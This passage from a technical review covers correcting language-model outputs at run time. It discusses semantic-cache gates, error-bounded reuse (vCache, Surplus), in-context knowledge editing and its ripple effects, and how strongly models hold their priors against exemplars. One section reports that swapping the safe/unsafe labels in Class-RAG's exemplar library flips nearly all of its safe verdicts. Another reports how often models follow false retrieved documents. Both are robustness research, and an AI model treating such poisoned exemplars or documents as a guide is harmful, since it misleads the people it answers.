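When deciding whether a fix applies to an input, it is better to ask whether the correction changes what the right output should be than whether the input is similar to the corrected one. *InstCache* (2024) checked the matches of a semantic cache by asking DeepSeek V3 whether two queries were similar, defined as having similar answers. That question suits a cache but would be too narrow for many fixes. If the Baby Shark fix covers all nursery songs, for example, it applies to "play wheels on the bus" even though the right parse contains a different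 title.

Putting a language model in front of every request also takes time and money. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) argues against this design because the extra calls slow down requests that a cache is supposed to speed up. It proposes Krites, in which a model judges borderline matches in the background. If the model approves a match, later requests can use the stored answer immediately. The added error is at most *εp*, where *ε* is the share of judged pairs that the model wrongly approves and *p* is the share of traffic that uses approved answers. If *ε* is 5% and *p* is 10%, the added error is at most 0.5% of all requests. The drawback for a hotfix is that the first user with a new paraphrase still gets the old error.

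A team can also use the similarity threshold to make a shortlist and have the language model check only those requests. In the example of a million requests, the threshold lets through 180 requests in scope and 1,000 outside it. If the model accepts 95% of the in-scope requests and rejects 95% of the others, the system applies the fix correctly to 171 requests and wrongly to 50. This raises precision from 15% to 77% and requires 1,180 extra model calls. The 95% rates are invented and probably optimistic, since the requests that a similarity search gets wrong are often hard to judge.

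Language models also disagree about which texts can share an answer. Cui and colleagues tested this with Surplus, a semantic cache that reuses as many answers as it can while keeping wrong ones below a chosen share of all requests. They set the limit at 1% and ran it on prompts from a chatbot-comparison site. When the benchmark's own labels determined which answers were interchangeable, Surplus reused answers for 25.5% of the prompts. This fell to between 8.5% and 8.8% when the model Qwen3-8B decided, and to 4.8% with Qwen3.8-27B, a larger and stricter model. The cache worked the same way each time, so most of the difference must come from the standard for an acceptable match. A developer who lets a language model decide when a fix applies should therefore first compare its decisions with those of the people responsible for the fix.

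### Showing the exemplar or replacing the answer

After a match, the software can show the stored exemplar to the model or return the exemplar's answer instead of the model's. If the model sees the exemplar, it may still answer correctly after a wrong match, but it may also fail to use a right one. Emphasizing the exemplar makes recovery from a wrong match less likely, as shown by CASPER's lower accuracy on ordinary requests when the guiding tag was used.

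To test whether the model would ignore a correction, Mitchell and colleagues kept SERAC's gate but showed the retrieved edit to the original model. This setup correctly answered 48.7% of the easy in-scope questions and 27.8% of the hard ones, compared with 98.6% and 91.3% for the full system. Both used the same gate, so nearly all of the loss came from how the model used the edit. The original model was a version of T5 with 770 million weights and no training in following edits. Current models would probably do much better, but retrieving the right edit doesn't ensure that a model applies it.

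A fix can replace the model's prediction on selected inputs. Schmaltz and Beam (2020), in *Coarse-to-Fine Memory Matching for Joint Retrieval and Classification*, tested this on a model that judges claims true or false from a sentence of Wikipedia. Other researchers had rewritten some of the sentences so that the correct label changed. The model was right on only 52.5% of the claims with rewritten evidence, barely better than chance. Schmaltz and Beam then added labelled examples from the same altered collection to a library. Whenever the evidence differed from the original Wikipedia sentence, their software replaced the model's prediction with the label of the nearest example in the library. Accuracy on those claims rose to 67.1%, and accuracy on all 712 claims rose from 70.8% to 78.1%.

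It isn't clear how much of this gain came from finding a good match. The researchers also tried reversing the model's label whenever the evidence had changed and the match was unusually distant. This crude rule reached 76.4% overall, less than two points below the library. The software also had exact information about which evidence had changed, which a gate for live requests rarely has.

Distance also helped identify unreliable predictions. Schmaltz and Beam accepted a prediction only if its match was closer than the average for correct predictions in training. Accuracy on the accepted predictions was 81.3%, but the system answered only 359 of the 712 claims. A hotfix system can use distance without refusing to answer, by leaving distant inputs to the original model.

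Replacement suits a task with two labels because any stored label is a possible answer. It works less well when the output has to contain details from the new input. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested caches on 10,000 different prompts, each of which needed its own response. GPTCache, which uses a fixed similarity threshold, returned old responses to new prompts that looked like earlier ones. The paper's system, GenCache, generates a response for the new prompt. When only the values changed, it handled over 97% of the prompts from the cache, with about 2% wrong hits. When the verbs changed too, it handled 84% and made more errors.

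A reasonable compromise is to replace the model's answer with the stored output when the match is almost certain and the output needs no changes, and otherwise to show the model the stored example. Databricks' Genie does roughly this with its stored queries.

### Thresholds with an error guarantee

Instead of guessing a threshold, a developer can specify an acceptable error rate and let the software work out when to reuse an answer. vCache does this separately for each stored prompt. Suppose the stored answer has a probability *p* of being right for a new request. If vCache sends such requests to the model with probability *τ* and reuses the answer otherwise, the chance of a wrong reuse is (1 − *τ*)(1 − *p*). Keeping that below a limit *δ* requires

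*τ* ≥ 1 − *δ* / (1 − *p*).

If the limit is 1% and the stored answer has a 95% chance of being right, *τ* must be at least 0.8, so vCache can reuse the answer at most one time in five. If that chance is 99% or higher, vCache can reuse the answer every time.

vCache estimates *p* from the similarity *s* with an S-shaped curve, *p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*γ*(*s* − *t*))). The position *t* and steepness *γ* are different for each stored prompt. Each time vCache sends a request to the model, it compares the new answer with the stored one and uses the result to refine the curve. With few comparisons, it assumes a cautious value of *p*. The guarantee holds only if the curve has the right shape and the requests are independent draws from a distribution that doesn't change.

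Schroeder and colleagues compared vCache with fixed thresholds on 60,000 chat prompts. The last column divides the wrong answers by the reused ones:

| Rule | Wrong answers, out of all requests | Reused answers, out of all requests | Wrong share of reused answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, 0.97 | 5.2% | 67% | 7.8% |
| Fixed threshold, 0.98 | 4.1% | 53% | 7.7% |
| Fixed threshold, 0.99 | 2.5% | 37% | 6.8% |
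| vCache, 2% limit | 0.5% | 41% | 1.2% |
| vCache, 3% limit | 1.1% | 46% | 2.4% |
| vCache, 5% limit | 2.0% | 54% | 3.7% |

Raising the fixed threshold from 0.97 to 0.99 nearly halved the number of reused answers but made each one only slightly more reliable. Fixed thresholds also got worse over time, because as a cache fills up, a new request is more likely to have a close neighbour with a different answer.

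Cui and colleagues later tested several rules on five streams of requests, with limits of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. A rule passed one of these 15 tests if it stayed within the limit in every run:

| Rule | Tests passed | Worst error, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold, 0.97 | 9 | 10.3 |
| Fixed threshold, 0.99 | 10 | 5.2 |
| One threshold set on the first 10% of requests | 12 | 18.0 |
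| vCache | 14 | 1.4 |
| Surplus | 15 | 0.84 |

The third rule uses conformal risk control, a statistical method whose guarantee assumes early requests are representative of later ones. It did worst on a stream sorted by category, where that assumption fails completely. vCache exceeded its limit on the same stream. On the three shuffled streams it was too cautious, with average errors of 12% to 55% of the limit.

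Much of this caution came from sparse evidence. vCache reused no answer until it had at least four comparisons for that stored prompt, and between 33% and 64% of its decisions on the shuffled streams involved prompts with fewer. Under this rule, a new hotfix would do nothing for its first few matches. Surplus shares evidence between paraphrases, so it can start sooner, and it reused 40% more answers than vCache on those streams. According to *MVR-cache* (2026), vCache's rule depends on the similarity between a prompt and its nearest neighbour. MVR-cache instead learns a better measure of that similarity. In Cui and colleagues' test on search queries with a 1% limit, this raised reuse only from 3.01% to 3.17%.

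Surplus also estimates how many errors it makes by sending the model a random 20% of the requests it could have answered from storage. For every wrong stored answer this audit finds, it counts four more that it served, because it serves four such requests for every one it audits. If the estimated errors exceed the limit, it reuses fewer answers. The estimate is right on average, whatever order the requests arrive in, provided that the comparison labels are right. Those labels may be too generous, since human reviewers were stricter than the benchmark on search queries.

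These guarantees don't transfer directly to hotfixes. Both caches limit errors as a share of all requests, but a fix usually applies to very few of them. In the example of a million requests, 1,000 wrong interventions are only 0.1% of the traffic, so the gate would meet a 1% limit even though 85% of its interventions were wrong. A limit for hotfixes should apply to the share of interventions that are wrong.

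A more basic problem is that vCache labels a stored answer correct if it matches what the model would have said. Even for ordinary answers, this only measures agreement with the model, which may be wrong. *Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3-8B correctly answered 63% of questions that took two steps of reasoning, but only 19% of those that took four. A hotfix exists to contradict the model, so each time the fix was right and the model repeated its old mistake, vCache would record a mismatch and become less likely to apply the fix.

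The audit would still work if people supplied the labels. With 1,180 interventions a day, a 20% sample would give reviewers 236 to read. About 200 of them would be wrong, so the team would know by the end of the first day that the gate was too loose.

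## How far a correction spreads: paraphrases, implications and chains of reasoning

A corrected fact has a clearer scope than the Baby Shark fix, because most of the other answers that have to change follow from the fact. Suppose a developer tells a model that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Researchers mostly use false corrections like this one to measure how far a correction spreads, because they can then be sure the model didn't already know the new answer.

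| Level | Question | Wanted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same question | What is the capital of Australia? | Sydney |
| Paraphrase | Which city is Australia's capital? | Sydney |
| Reversed question | Sydney is the capital of which country? | Australia |
| Direct implication | Is Canberra the capital of Australia? | No |
| Two-step question | In which state is Australia's capital? | New South Wales |
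| Same subject, different question | What currency does Australia use? | the Australian dollar, as before |
| Same question, different subject | What is the capital of New Zealand? | Wellington, as before |

Answering the two-step question requires combining the fix with a fact the model learned in training, that Sydney is in New South Wales. The last two rows are near misses, like those in SERAC's hard test.

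Even when a correction states a fact, it can be unclear what else should change. If a model is told that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it isn't clear whether it should also conclude that the Australian parliament has moved there. Benchmarks mostly avoid such questions by treating a fact as a link between two things, such as a country and its capital, and following one link at a time.

### Demonstrations that copy, update and retain

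The simplest way to edit a fact through the prompt is to state it before the question, with an opening such as "Imagine that". In-context knowledge editing (IKE), which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds demonstrations of how to treat the new fact. Nafee, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Retriever for In-Context Knowledge Editing via Policy Optimization*, illustrate the three types with an invented change to the official language of Brazil:

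| Type | Demonstration | What it teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Copy | The official language of Brazil is → Spanish | Give the new answer to the original question |
| Update | Brazil's national language has been changed to → Spanish | Give it to a paraphrase too |
| Retain | The official language of Canada is → English | Leave related facts alone |

IKE uses embeddings to choose demonstrations similar to the fact being corrected. None of its three types of demonstration shows a reversed question, an implication or a two-step question, so the model has to handle these without an example.

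The demonstrations make a large difference on the levels they cover. Nafee and colleagues tested the eight-billion-weight Llama 3.1 on COUNTERFACT, which has about 22,000 records with invented changes. After an "Imagine that" prompt, the model gave the new answer to 61% of the original questions and 34% of the paraphrases, and kept the old answer for 43% of the neighbouring facts. With IKE's demonstrations, these figures rose to 76%, 67% and 76%.

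IKE's success rates were competitive with those of weight editing when it appeared. Results from later teams vary a good deal with the model. The table adds figures from Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, who also used COUNTERFACT:

| IKE re-run by | Model | Same question | Paraphrase | Neighbouring facts kept |
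|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nafee and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 76% | 67% | 76% |
| Nafee and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion weights | 75% | 69% | 78% |
| Nafee and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% | 52% | 57% |
| Wang and colleagues | Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 78% | 68% | 52% |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral, 7 billion weights | 58% | 81% | 60% |

Nafee and colleagues checked whether the model produced the new answer, while Wang and colleagues only required it to assign the new answer a higher probability than the old one. Mistral did better on paraphrases than on the original questions, for no obvious reason.

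### Ripple effects and longer chains

Cohen and colleagues (2024) call the other facts that have to change along with an edited one "ripple effects". Their benchmark covers aliases of the subject, facts that follow from the edit, and facts that should not change. In their comparison, the plain "Imagine that" prompt did better than methods that edit weights.

*Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) compares ten editing methods with a text library, using invented facts from this benchmark. One edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria. The model should then say that his country's currency is the Syrian pound and that his mother is still Irmelin DiCaprio. To check that the edit hasn't erased the original fact, another question asks for his country of citizenship "which is not Syria", and the answer should be America.

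The library system, selective contextual reasoning (SCR), works in two stages. An embedding search finds the stored facts closest to the question, and the language model picks the most relevant one or rejects them all. If it picks one, it then answers with that fact in the prompt. Otherwise it answers the question alone. He and colleagues made all 839 edits before testing, and counted an answer as correct if the right words appeared within its first 30 tokens. Llama 3.1 gave these results:

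| Method | Same question | Paraphrase | Aliases, reversals and implications | Unrelated answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.1% | 0.1% | 7.9% | 100% |
| AlphaEdit, which changes weights | 58.5% | 42.4% | 13.8% | 16.9% |
| GRACE, which stores internal states | 95.4% | 0.1% | 8.0% | 98.4% |
| SCR | 92.4% | 83.6% | 35.3% | 98.0% |

GRACE behaved much like an exact-match filter. It answered the original questions almost perfectly, but its corrections did not carry over to paraphrases or deeper questions. SCR's corrections carried over to most paraphrases, but its score on the deeper questions rose by only 27 of a possible 92 points, about 30% of the possible gain. The score on the deeper questions was 37.3% with Mistral and 25.7% with the older Llama 2.

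These figures may slightly understate how far SCR's corrections spread. The published example of an alias question asks for the citizenship of "Di Caprio" and gives the right answer as "USA", although by the test's definition it should be Syria. This may be a misprint, but any such labels in the data would cause successful corrections to be scored as errors.

Methods that change weights also perform worse when hundreds of edits are made in sequence, which several of them were not designed for. After only ten edits to Llama 2, a method called WISE, which keeps its edits in additional weights, scored 32% on the deeper questions, close to SCR's 37%. But it preserved 35% of the unrelated answers, compared with 93% for SCR. Ten edits are too few for precise figures, but the results suggest that the advantage of correcting with text over changing weights is smaller for implications than for preserving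 unrelated answers.

MQuAKE, a benchmark that Zhong and colleagues published in 2023, tests models on questions that take several steps to answer. The researchers change one or more facts in a chain and ask only for the final answer, so a model can't succeed by repeating an edited fact. Models with edited weights could usually recall the new facts but mostly failed the questions that depended on them.

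### When the search misses the fix

A two-step question may share few words with the fix it needs. For example, "In which state is the capital of the country where Cate Blanchett was born?" doesn't mention Australia. A search with the question's embedding will probably rank stored facts about actors or birthplaces higher and may not retrieve the Sydney fix, because the search runs before the model has worked out that the country is Australia.

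Zhong and colleagues dealt with this by searching more than once. Their system, MeLLo, has the model break the question into smaller ones and answer them in turn. After each tentative answer, MeLLo searches the library for an edited fact and asks the model whether the two conflict. If they do, the model continues with the edited fact. For the question about Cate Blanchett, the second search would use "What is the capital of Australia?", which matches the fix almost exactly. MeLLo beat the weight-editing methods on MQuAKE by a wide margin, but it needs several model calls per question and depends on the model to divide the question correctly.

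SCR searches only once. He et al. tested it with three search models on ZsRE, another set of invented facts. Replacing the best search model with a weaker one, ANCE, lowered scores on paraphrases by less than one percentage point with all three language models, but it lowered scores on questions that required reasoning from the new fact by four to six points. A developer who tests a search model only on paraphrases could easily miss the larger drop.

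The wording of SCR's relevance check may also block some implied questions. The model is instructed to report that no fact is relevant if the stored facts can't answer the question. But the Sydney fix can't answer "In which state is Australia's capital?" without the additional fact of where Sydney is, so a model that followed the instruction literally would reject the fix. This is another reason for a gate to test whether a correction changes the right answer. SCR also passes on only one fact, so the model can't receive both corrections when a question depends on two.

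Retrieving more candidates makes it less likely that the right fact is missing, but gives the model more chances to pick a wrong one. He and colleagues compared one, three, five and ten candidates. With Llama 2, five usually gave the best overall result on the ripple-effects data, but many more unrelated answers changed. On ZsRE, Llama 2 did best with one candidate, especially on the original questions and those that required reasoning. Llama 3.1 did best with five candidates on the ripple-effects data and three on ZsRE. They generally recommend three or five, but the best number depends on both the model and the library.

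Retrieval errors also make models less accurate at answering questions about images. In *CRANE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a system that retrieves new facts by comparing pictures, text or both. On questions about news images and Wikipedia subjects, the untrained model was right 55.2% of the time with retrieved facts and 67.8% when the researchers supplied the right fact. A version trained to use such facts scored 69.8% with retrieved facts and 87.0% with the right fact supplied. Retrieval errors therefore lowered accuracy by 13 to 17 points, but the untrained model still got almost a third of the questions wrong when it was given the right fact.

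### When the model has the fix but doesn't use it

Huang and colleagues studied this failure by giving models the new fact directly, with no search. In one test, the picture showed the distinctive Central Library of UNAM, a university in Mexico, but the new fact identified it as Brasenose College, Oxford. Vision-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, recognized the library and rejected the new fact.

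The researchers separated cases like this from ones in which the picture was compatible with the new fact. They also showed each model a different photograph of the same subject, which is the visual equivalent of a paraphrase. With IKE, the models succeeded this often:

| Model | Picture fits the new fact | Picture contradicts the new fact |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 99.7% | 92.3% |
| Vision-R1 | 57.2% | 10.8% |
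| Qwen2.5-VL | 23.7% | 6.1% |

An edit counted as a success only if the answer was right and the model's reasoning relied on the new fact. Huang and colleagues conclude that in-context edits fail specifically on models that can reason against them. But by their description, Qwen2.5-VL has no built-in written reasoning, and it did worse than Vision-R1. The cause may be more general. For example, newer models may rely more on their own recognition of a picture. Models also reject stated facts when no picture is involved, but this has more to do with how strongly they favour their own answer.

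A model could accept a new fact without reasoning from it. On multi-step questions with IKE, the models used the edited subject as an intermediate step in at most 0.4% of cases and almost always continued from what the picture showed instead. This was true even of LLaVA-1.5, which had accepted nearly all the new facts when asked about them directly. A fix can therefore pass every paraphrase test and still not change the model's answers to questions that depend on it.

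Training can improve how a model uses corrections. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL on 6,000 worked examples that showed when to use a supplied fact and when to ignore it, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and learns from the ones that score well. The facts in training differed from those in the test, so the model was learning how to treat a correction. The resulting system, CRANE, used the new fact in 96.9% of the multi-step questions whose picture contradicted it.

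Yet only 40.8% of its final answers to those questions were right. A version trained without the worked examples used the fact 35.9% of the time and answered 27.3% of the questions correctly. The worked examples therefore increased use of the fix much more than they increased correct answers. The chain of reasoning presumably broke at a later step, where the model had to know something about the new subject. Changing how the fix is stored or matched would not repair that.

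*Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to write out the steps from an edited fact to an answer. Its system, CoT2Edit, learned from about 3,000 worked examples and about 10,000 generated ones. For each question, it retrieves the most similar edited fact and reasons from it. This takes 1.93 seconds per question, slightly longer than IKE's 1.71. EditCoT, which uses a separate model to write out its reasoning, takes 4.07 seconds.

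Fu and colleagues report results on MQuAKE for a version of Llama 3 with eight billion weights. The second column is a measure they call neighbourhood success, which they treat as evidence of multi-step reasoning:

| Method | Edited fact | Neighbourhood success |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, which changes weights | 81.2% | 64.0% |
| AlphaEdit, which changes weights | 97.1% | 73.6% |
| IKE | 86.6% | 65.4% |
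| EditCoT | 90.6% | 78.7% |
| CoT2Edit | 99.95% | 92.0% |

In this comparison, IKE had no clear advantage over weight editing. But weight editing scored surprisingly well, given how badly such methods did on the multi-step questions in Zhong and colleagues' original tests. Neighbourhood success may therefore be an easier test than correctly answering the last step of a chain. CoT2Edit was also trained on 2,000 entries from MQuAKE, so its MQuAKE score is a poor guide to how it handles unfamiliar questions.

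COUNTERFACT is a fairer test of CoT2Edit because it was not in the training data. CoT2Edit answered 89.5% of its paraphrases correctly, compared with 74.3% for IKE and 50.5% for CoT2Edit's model without the additional training. At least for models of this size, asking a model to reason from a correction is evidently not enough if it hasn't learned how. A single round of training took at most four hours, and developers could then add facts without repeating it.

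### When the fix changes neighbouring answers

The IKE tests put the new fact in the prompt for every question, including questions about neighbouring facts. The results on those neighbouring questions therefore show what happens when a gate adds a correction it should have left out. Retain demonstrations are meant to keep the answers to such questions from changing, but they take up space in the prompt and can weaken the edit. Nafee and colleagues built DR-IKE, which learns how many to include.

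DR-IKE leaves the copy and update demonstrations fixed. A small retriever assigns a probability to each candidate retain demonstration, and the system adds them in order while their probability exceeds a threshold. During training, the language model answers the edited question after each addition. The retriever gains a point if the model gives the new answer and loses a point if it doesn't. If adding a demonstration turns a right answer into a wrong one, the threshold rises.

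The reward has an obvious gap. Retain demonstrations exist to protect other questions, but the reward looks only at the edited one. The results for Llama 3.1 show the consequence. The last column is the harmonic mean of the other three, *S* = 3 / (1/*a* + 1/*b* + 1/*c*), which falls sharply if any one of them is low:

| Retain demonstrations | Same question | Paraphrase | Neighbouring facts kept | *S* |
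|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (IKE) | 76% | 67% | 76% | 0.727 |
| Best half, as ranked by the retriever | 86% | 71% | 78% | 0.779 |
| Learned number (DR-IKE) | 89% | 81% | 66% | 0.775 |

Keeping the best half improved all three scores. The learned number did better on the edited fact and its paraphrases, but lost ten points on neighbouring facts. Overall it was no better than keeping half, and with Qwen 2.5 it was slightly worse (0.779 against 0.795). The test had only 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, DR-IKE raised success on paraphrases from 52% to 83% but lowered retention from 57% to 46%. Its prompts were also shorter, which cut the time per question with Llama 3.1 from 6.5 seconds to 3.8.

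In August 2026, Wang and colleagues addressed the gap with a reward that counts all three goals:

*r* = *R* − *λ*₁*C*₁ − *λ*₂*C*₂

Here *R* is 1 if the edit works on the original question, *C*₁ is 1 if it fails on a paraphrase, and *C*₂ is 1 if it changes a neighbouring fact. The weights *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are fixed in advance. If both are 0.5, a prompt that gets the original question and the paraphrase right but changes a neighbouring fact earns 0.5, while one that gets everything right earns 1. DR-IKE's reward doesn't distinguish between these two prompts.

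Their system, MO-IKE, also chooses and orders all three types of demonstration, and decides when to stop. For each training question it builds several prompts, scores them, and makes the choices behind the better ones more likely. On Llama 3.2, it compared with the earlier systems as follows:

| Method | Same question | Paraphrase | Neighbouring facts kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| IKE | 78.0% | 68.0% | 52.0% |
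| DR-IKE | 85.0% | 77.0% | 34.7% |
| MO-IKE | 92.0% | 79.0% | 57.7% |

Averaged over five training runs, MO-IKE kept 63.4% of neighbouring facts and DR-IKE kept 41.0%, while their success on paraphrases was almost the same. The new reward explains only part of the difference. When Wang and colleagues removed both penalties, MO-IKE still kept 50.0% of neighbouring facts, so about two thirds of its 23-point lead in the table came from the other changes. A retriever trained with Llama 3.2 worked as well on Mistral as one trained with Mistral, which is useful to developers who expect to replace their model.

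MO-IKE still kept only 47% of neighbouring facts on the ripple-effects data and 22% on ZsRE, perhaps partly because a small model never knew some of them. SCR kept 94% to 98% of unrelated answers on the ripple-effects data, because its relevance check usually removed the fix before the model answered. The two teams chose their questions and calculated their scores differently, but the gap is large. Keeping an irrelevant fix out of the prompt seems more effective than including it with demonstrations of when to ignore it.

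Written reasoning can make an irrelevant fix more disruptive. Huang and colleagues gave models new facts unrelated to the picture they were asked about, and checked whether the fact affected the answer or the reasoning. With IKE, the fact affected neither in 84.5% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL, but only 51.5% for Vision-R1. With CRANE, the figure was 68.1%. Adding a similarity threshold to CRANE's search raised this to 75.4%, while the rate at which the search found the right fact when one applied fell only from 91.6% to 90.4%.

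CoT2Edit had a similar drawback. On ZsRE, it left 73% of unrelated answers unchanged with Llama 3 and 86% with a larger Qwen model. Fu and colleagues report 100% for IKE on the same test. That is far above the retention Nafee and Wang measured, so the unrelated questions were probably asked without IKE's prompt. Still, a model that has learned to reason from a supplied fact may try to do so even when the fact is irrelevant to the question.

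### Invented facts and real corrections

Nearly all these results come from invented changes. These include the changes in COUNTERFACT, in the ripple-effects data and version of ZsRE that He and colleagues used, and in CRANE's tests with contradictory pictures. MQuAKE includes some facts that really changed over time, and the news images in CRANE's retrieval test are closer to ordinary use.

An invented fact is in some ways harder to apply than a real one because it contradicts everything the model has read about the subject. A model that refuses to call a Mexican library an Oxford college is arguably behaving well. A real correction often agrees with the other evidence in the prompt. For example, if a photograph shows a shop's new name, the model can apply a fix that supplies the same name without overriding conflicting evidence.

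Invented facts also make chains easier because the new answer is usually familiar, such as Sydney or Syria, so the model can already supply the state or currency needed for the next step. A real correction might instead name a company's new chief executive, who doesn't appear in the model's training data. The model could repeat the name but not answer questions about where that person studied or which firm they left. The fix would then fail at the second step, even if the system always retrieved the correction and the model always used it.

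A developer can store the most likely follow-up facts with the correction, but can't foresee them all. For example, a change of president also changes the answer to a question about which school the president's grandchild attends. A stored correction about the election won't contain the name of the school.

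## When the correction and the model's own judgement disagree

Developers usually write a fix because the model's own answer was wrong, so the fix and the model tend to disagree. A model that always follows its exemplars will repeat any mistake in the library. It will also apply fixes that the gate retrieved by accident, as CASPER did when it searched for recipes with Nicholas and Natasha. Always keeping the model's own answer would prevent these errors, but it would also make good fixes useless. Real models follow some fixes and not others, depending on their training and on how strongly they favour their own answer.

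### Class-RAG with every label reversed

Chen and colleagues tested how closely Class-RAG, Meta's content filter, follows its library of exemplars. They swapped all the safe and unsafe labels in the library and removed the explanations. They then repeated the test on 17,260 requests from the collection that the library came from. With the correct labels, the filter had misjudged 3 of them.

| Correct verdict | Requests | Verdicts that flipped | Share |
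|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,184 | 8,142 | 99.49% |
| Unsafe | 9,076 | 1,115 | 12.29% |

The filter followed the false labels almost every time when that meant blocking a harmless request, but in only just over one case in ten when it meant letting a harmful one through.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the safety training of Llama 3, the model they fine-tuned. They say this training was designed to prevent harmful responses, and that the model has memorized unsafe content. That is plausible, but the filter's own fine-tuning could have had the same effect if it taught the filter to answer "unsafe" whenever either the request or a close exemplar seemed unsafe. With reversed labels, the filter would then change its verdict on a harmless request about a beach, because it would retrieve similar requests marked unsafe. It would still judge a request for a violent picture unsafe,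 however the exemplars were labelled, because the request itself mentions violence.

One way to distinguish between the two explanations is to build the filter twice, once from a version of Llama 3 with safety training and once from a version without it. Meta released both, and the name in the paper, Llama-3-8b, doesn't show which one the team used. If safety training is the cause, the filter built without it should change far more of its "unsafe" verdicts to "safe". Another test is to replace the words "safe" and "unsafe" with neutral symbols throughout the training data and the library. If the difference remains, the meaning of the word "unsafe" can't be the cause.

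The test also differs from an ordinary repair because the requests labelled safe were in fact harmful, so the verdicts that stayed "unsafe" were correct. Developers normally add a safe exemplar to unblock a harmless request, and the filter's verdict may change more easily in that case. Chen and colleagues still treat the weak response to safe exemplars as a fault and plan to work on it. Until someone tests real repairs, a team should expect a mistaken "unsafe" entry to change more verdicts than a mistaken "safe" one.

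### Reversed labels in general-purpose models

Class-RAG was trained to use exemplars. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reports an earlier, similar test on models without that training. The researchers gave each model 16 examples per label, for tasks such as judging whether a review is positive, and reversed a growing share of the labels. The test questions kept their correct answers, so a model that followed the reversed examples would score far below 50%.

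When all the labels in the examples were reversed, the accuracy of text-davinci-002, a large OpenAI model of the time, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the model made about 84% of that change. Small models hardly changed their answers. The largest GPT-3 model's accuracy fell only to the level of guessing, which suggests that the examples disrupted its answers without teaching it the new labels. Wei and colleagues concluded that the ability to override a prior emerges as models get larger, even though larger models presumably have stronger priors.

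Training Google's PaLM to follow instructions made it better at learning from examples, but also more reliant on what a label normally means. The instruction-trained versions learned meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" better than the original did. With reversed labels, the original followed the examples often enough that its score against the correct labels fell as low as 31%, while the instruction-trained versions never fell below guessing. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) trained models on examples with arbitrary labels, much like CASPER's random numbers. This restored their ability to follow reversed labels on some tasks, although the training had included none.

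Small models still did only about as well as chance in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), which gave them reversed labels for two sets of film reviews. Their answers matched those labels 51.6% and 52.6% of the time.

### How many examples it takes to outweigh a prior

A simple calculation shows why one or two examples may not be enough. Suppose the assistant gives PLAY_MUSIC a 95% chance of being the right intent for "play baby shark" and PLAY_MEDIA a 5% chance. The odds in favour of PLAY_MEDIA are 1 to 19, and their natural logarithm is about −2.94. Now suppose that each contrary example doubles those odds, which adds 0.69 to the logarithm. After *N* examples,

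log odds = −2.94 + 0.69*N*.

PLAY_MEDIA becomes the more likely answer at the fifth example, with odds of 32 to 19, or a 63% chance. The model needs nine examples to become as confident in the new answer as it was in the old one. The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the ninth example counts as much as the first.

In real models, later examples add less. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe the effect of examples as

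log odds = *b* + *γN*^(1−*α*),

where *b* is the prior, *γ* is the strength of the evidence, and *α* determines how quickly additional examples lose their force. The new answer becomes the more likely one at

*N*\* = (−*b* / *γ*)^(1/(1−*α*)).

With *α* = 0, this is the calculation above. The table also shows the result for *α* = 0.5, another invented value:

| Prior confidence in the old answer | Examples needed, *α* = 0 | Examples needed, *α* = 0.5 |
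|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 5 | 19 |
| 99% | 7 | 44 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 100 |

Bigelow and colleagues tested their formula mainly on the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They filled its prompt with up to 128 answers that a certain kind of person, such as a narcissist, might give to yes-or-no questions, and measured how likely the model was to answer the same way. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with results they hadn't used to fit it. They also found a similar pattern on a sentiment task with swapped labels. But they fitted *b*, *γ* and *α* to the model's average behaviour, so a developer can't use the formula to predict the effect of a single new fix.

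The formula implies that the model's behaviour changes slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off. With *α* = 0.5, five Baby Shark exemplars would raise the chance of PLAY_MEDIA from 5% to only 20%. A developer who saw no change after adding them might decide that exemplars don't work, when the problem is a strong prior. Adding more exemplars to the library wouldn't necessarily help, because CASPER retrieves only five and Class-RAG only four.

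However, a retrieved fix may be much stronger evidence than one answer from a narcissist, because it closely resembles the new request. In He and colleagues' tests of factual corrections, a single stored fact usually changed the answer to the original question. The calculation is therefore less useful for deciding how many exemplars to store than for explaining why some fixes are harder to make.

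### When a retrieved document is false

Many systems retrieve documents to help a model answer questions, and a false document creates the same conflict as a bad fix. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions about subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. Each question came with a document that contained either the right answer or an altered one. The table covers the cases in which either the document or the model's own answer was right, but not both. In the remaining cases, the model gave some other answer.

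| Model | Document wrong: kept its own answer | Document wrong: followed the document | Document right: followed the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 38.8% | 49.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 79.3% |

Claude Opus resisted false documents much better than GPT-4o did and accepted correct ones just as often, so a model can get better at resisting false information without rejecting more correct information.

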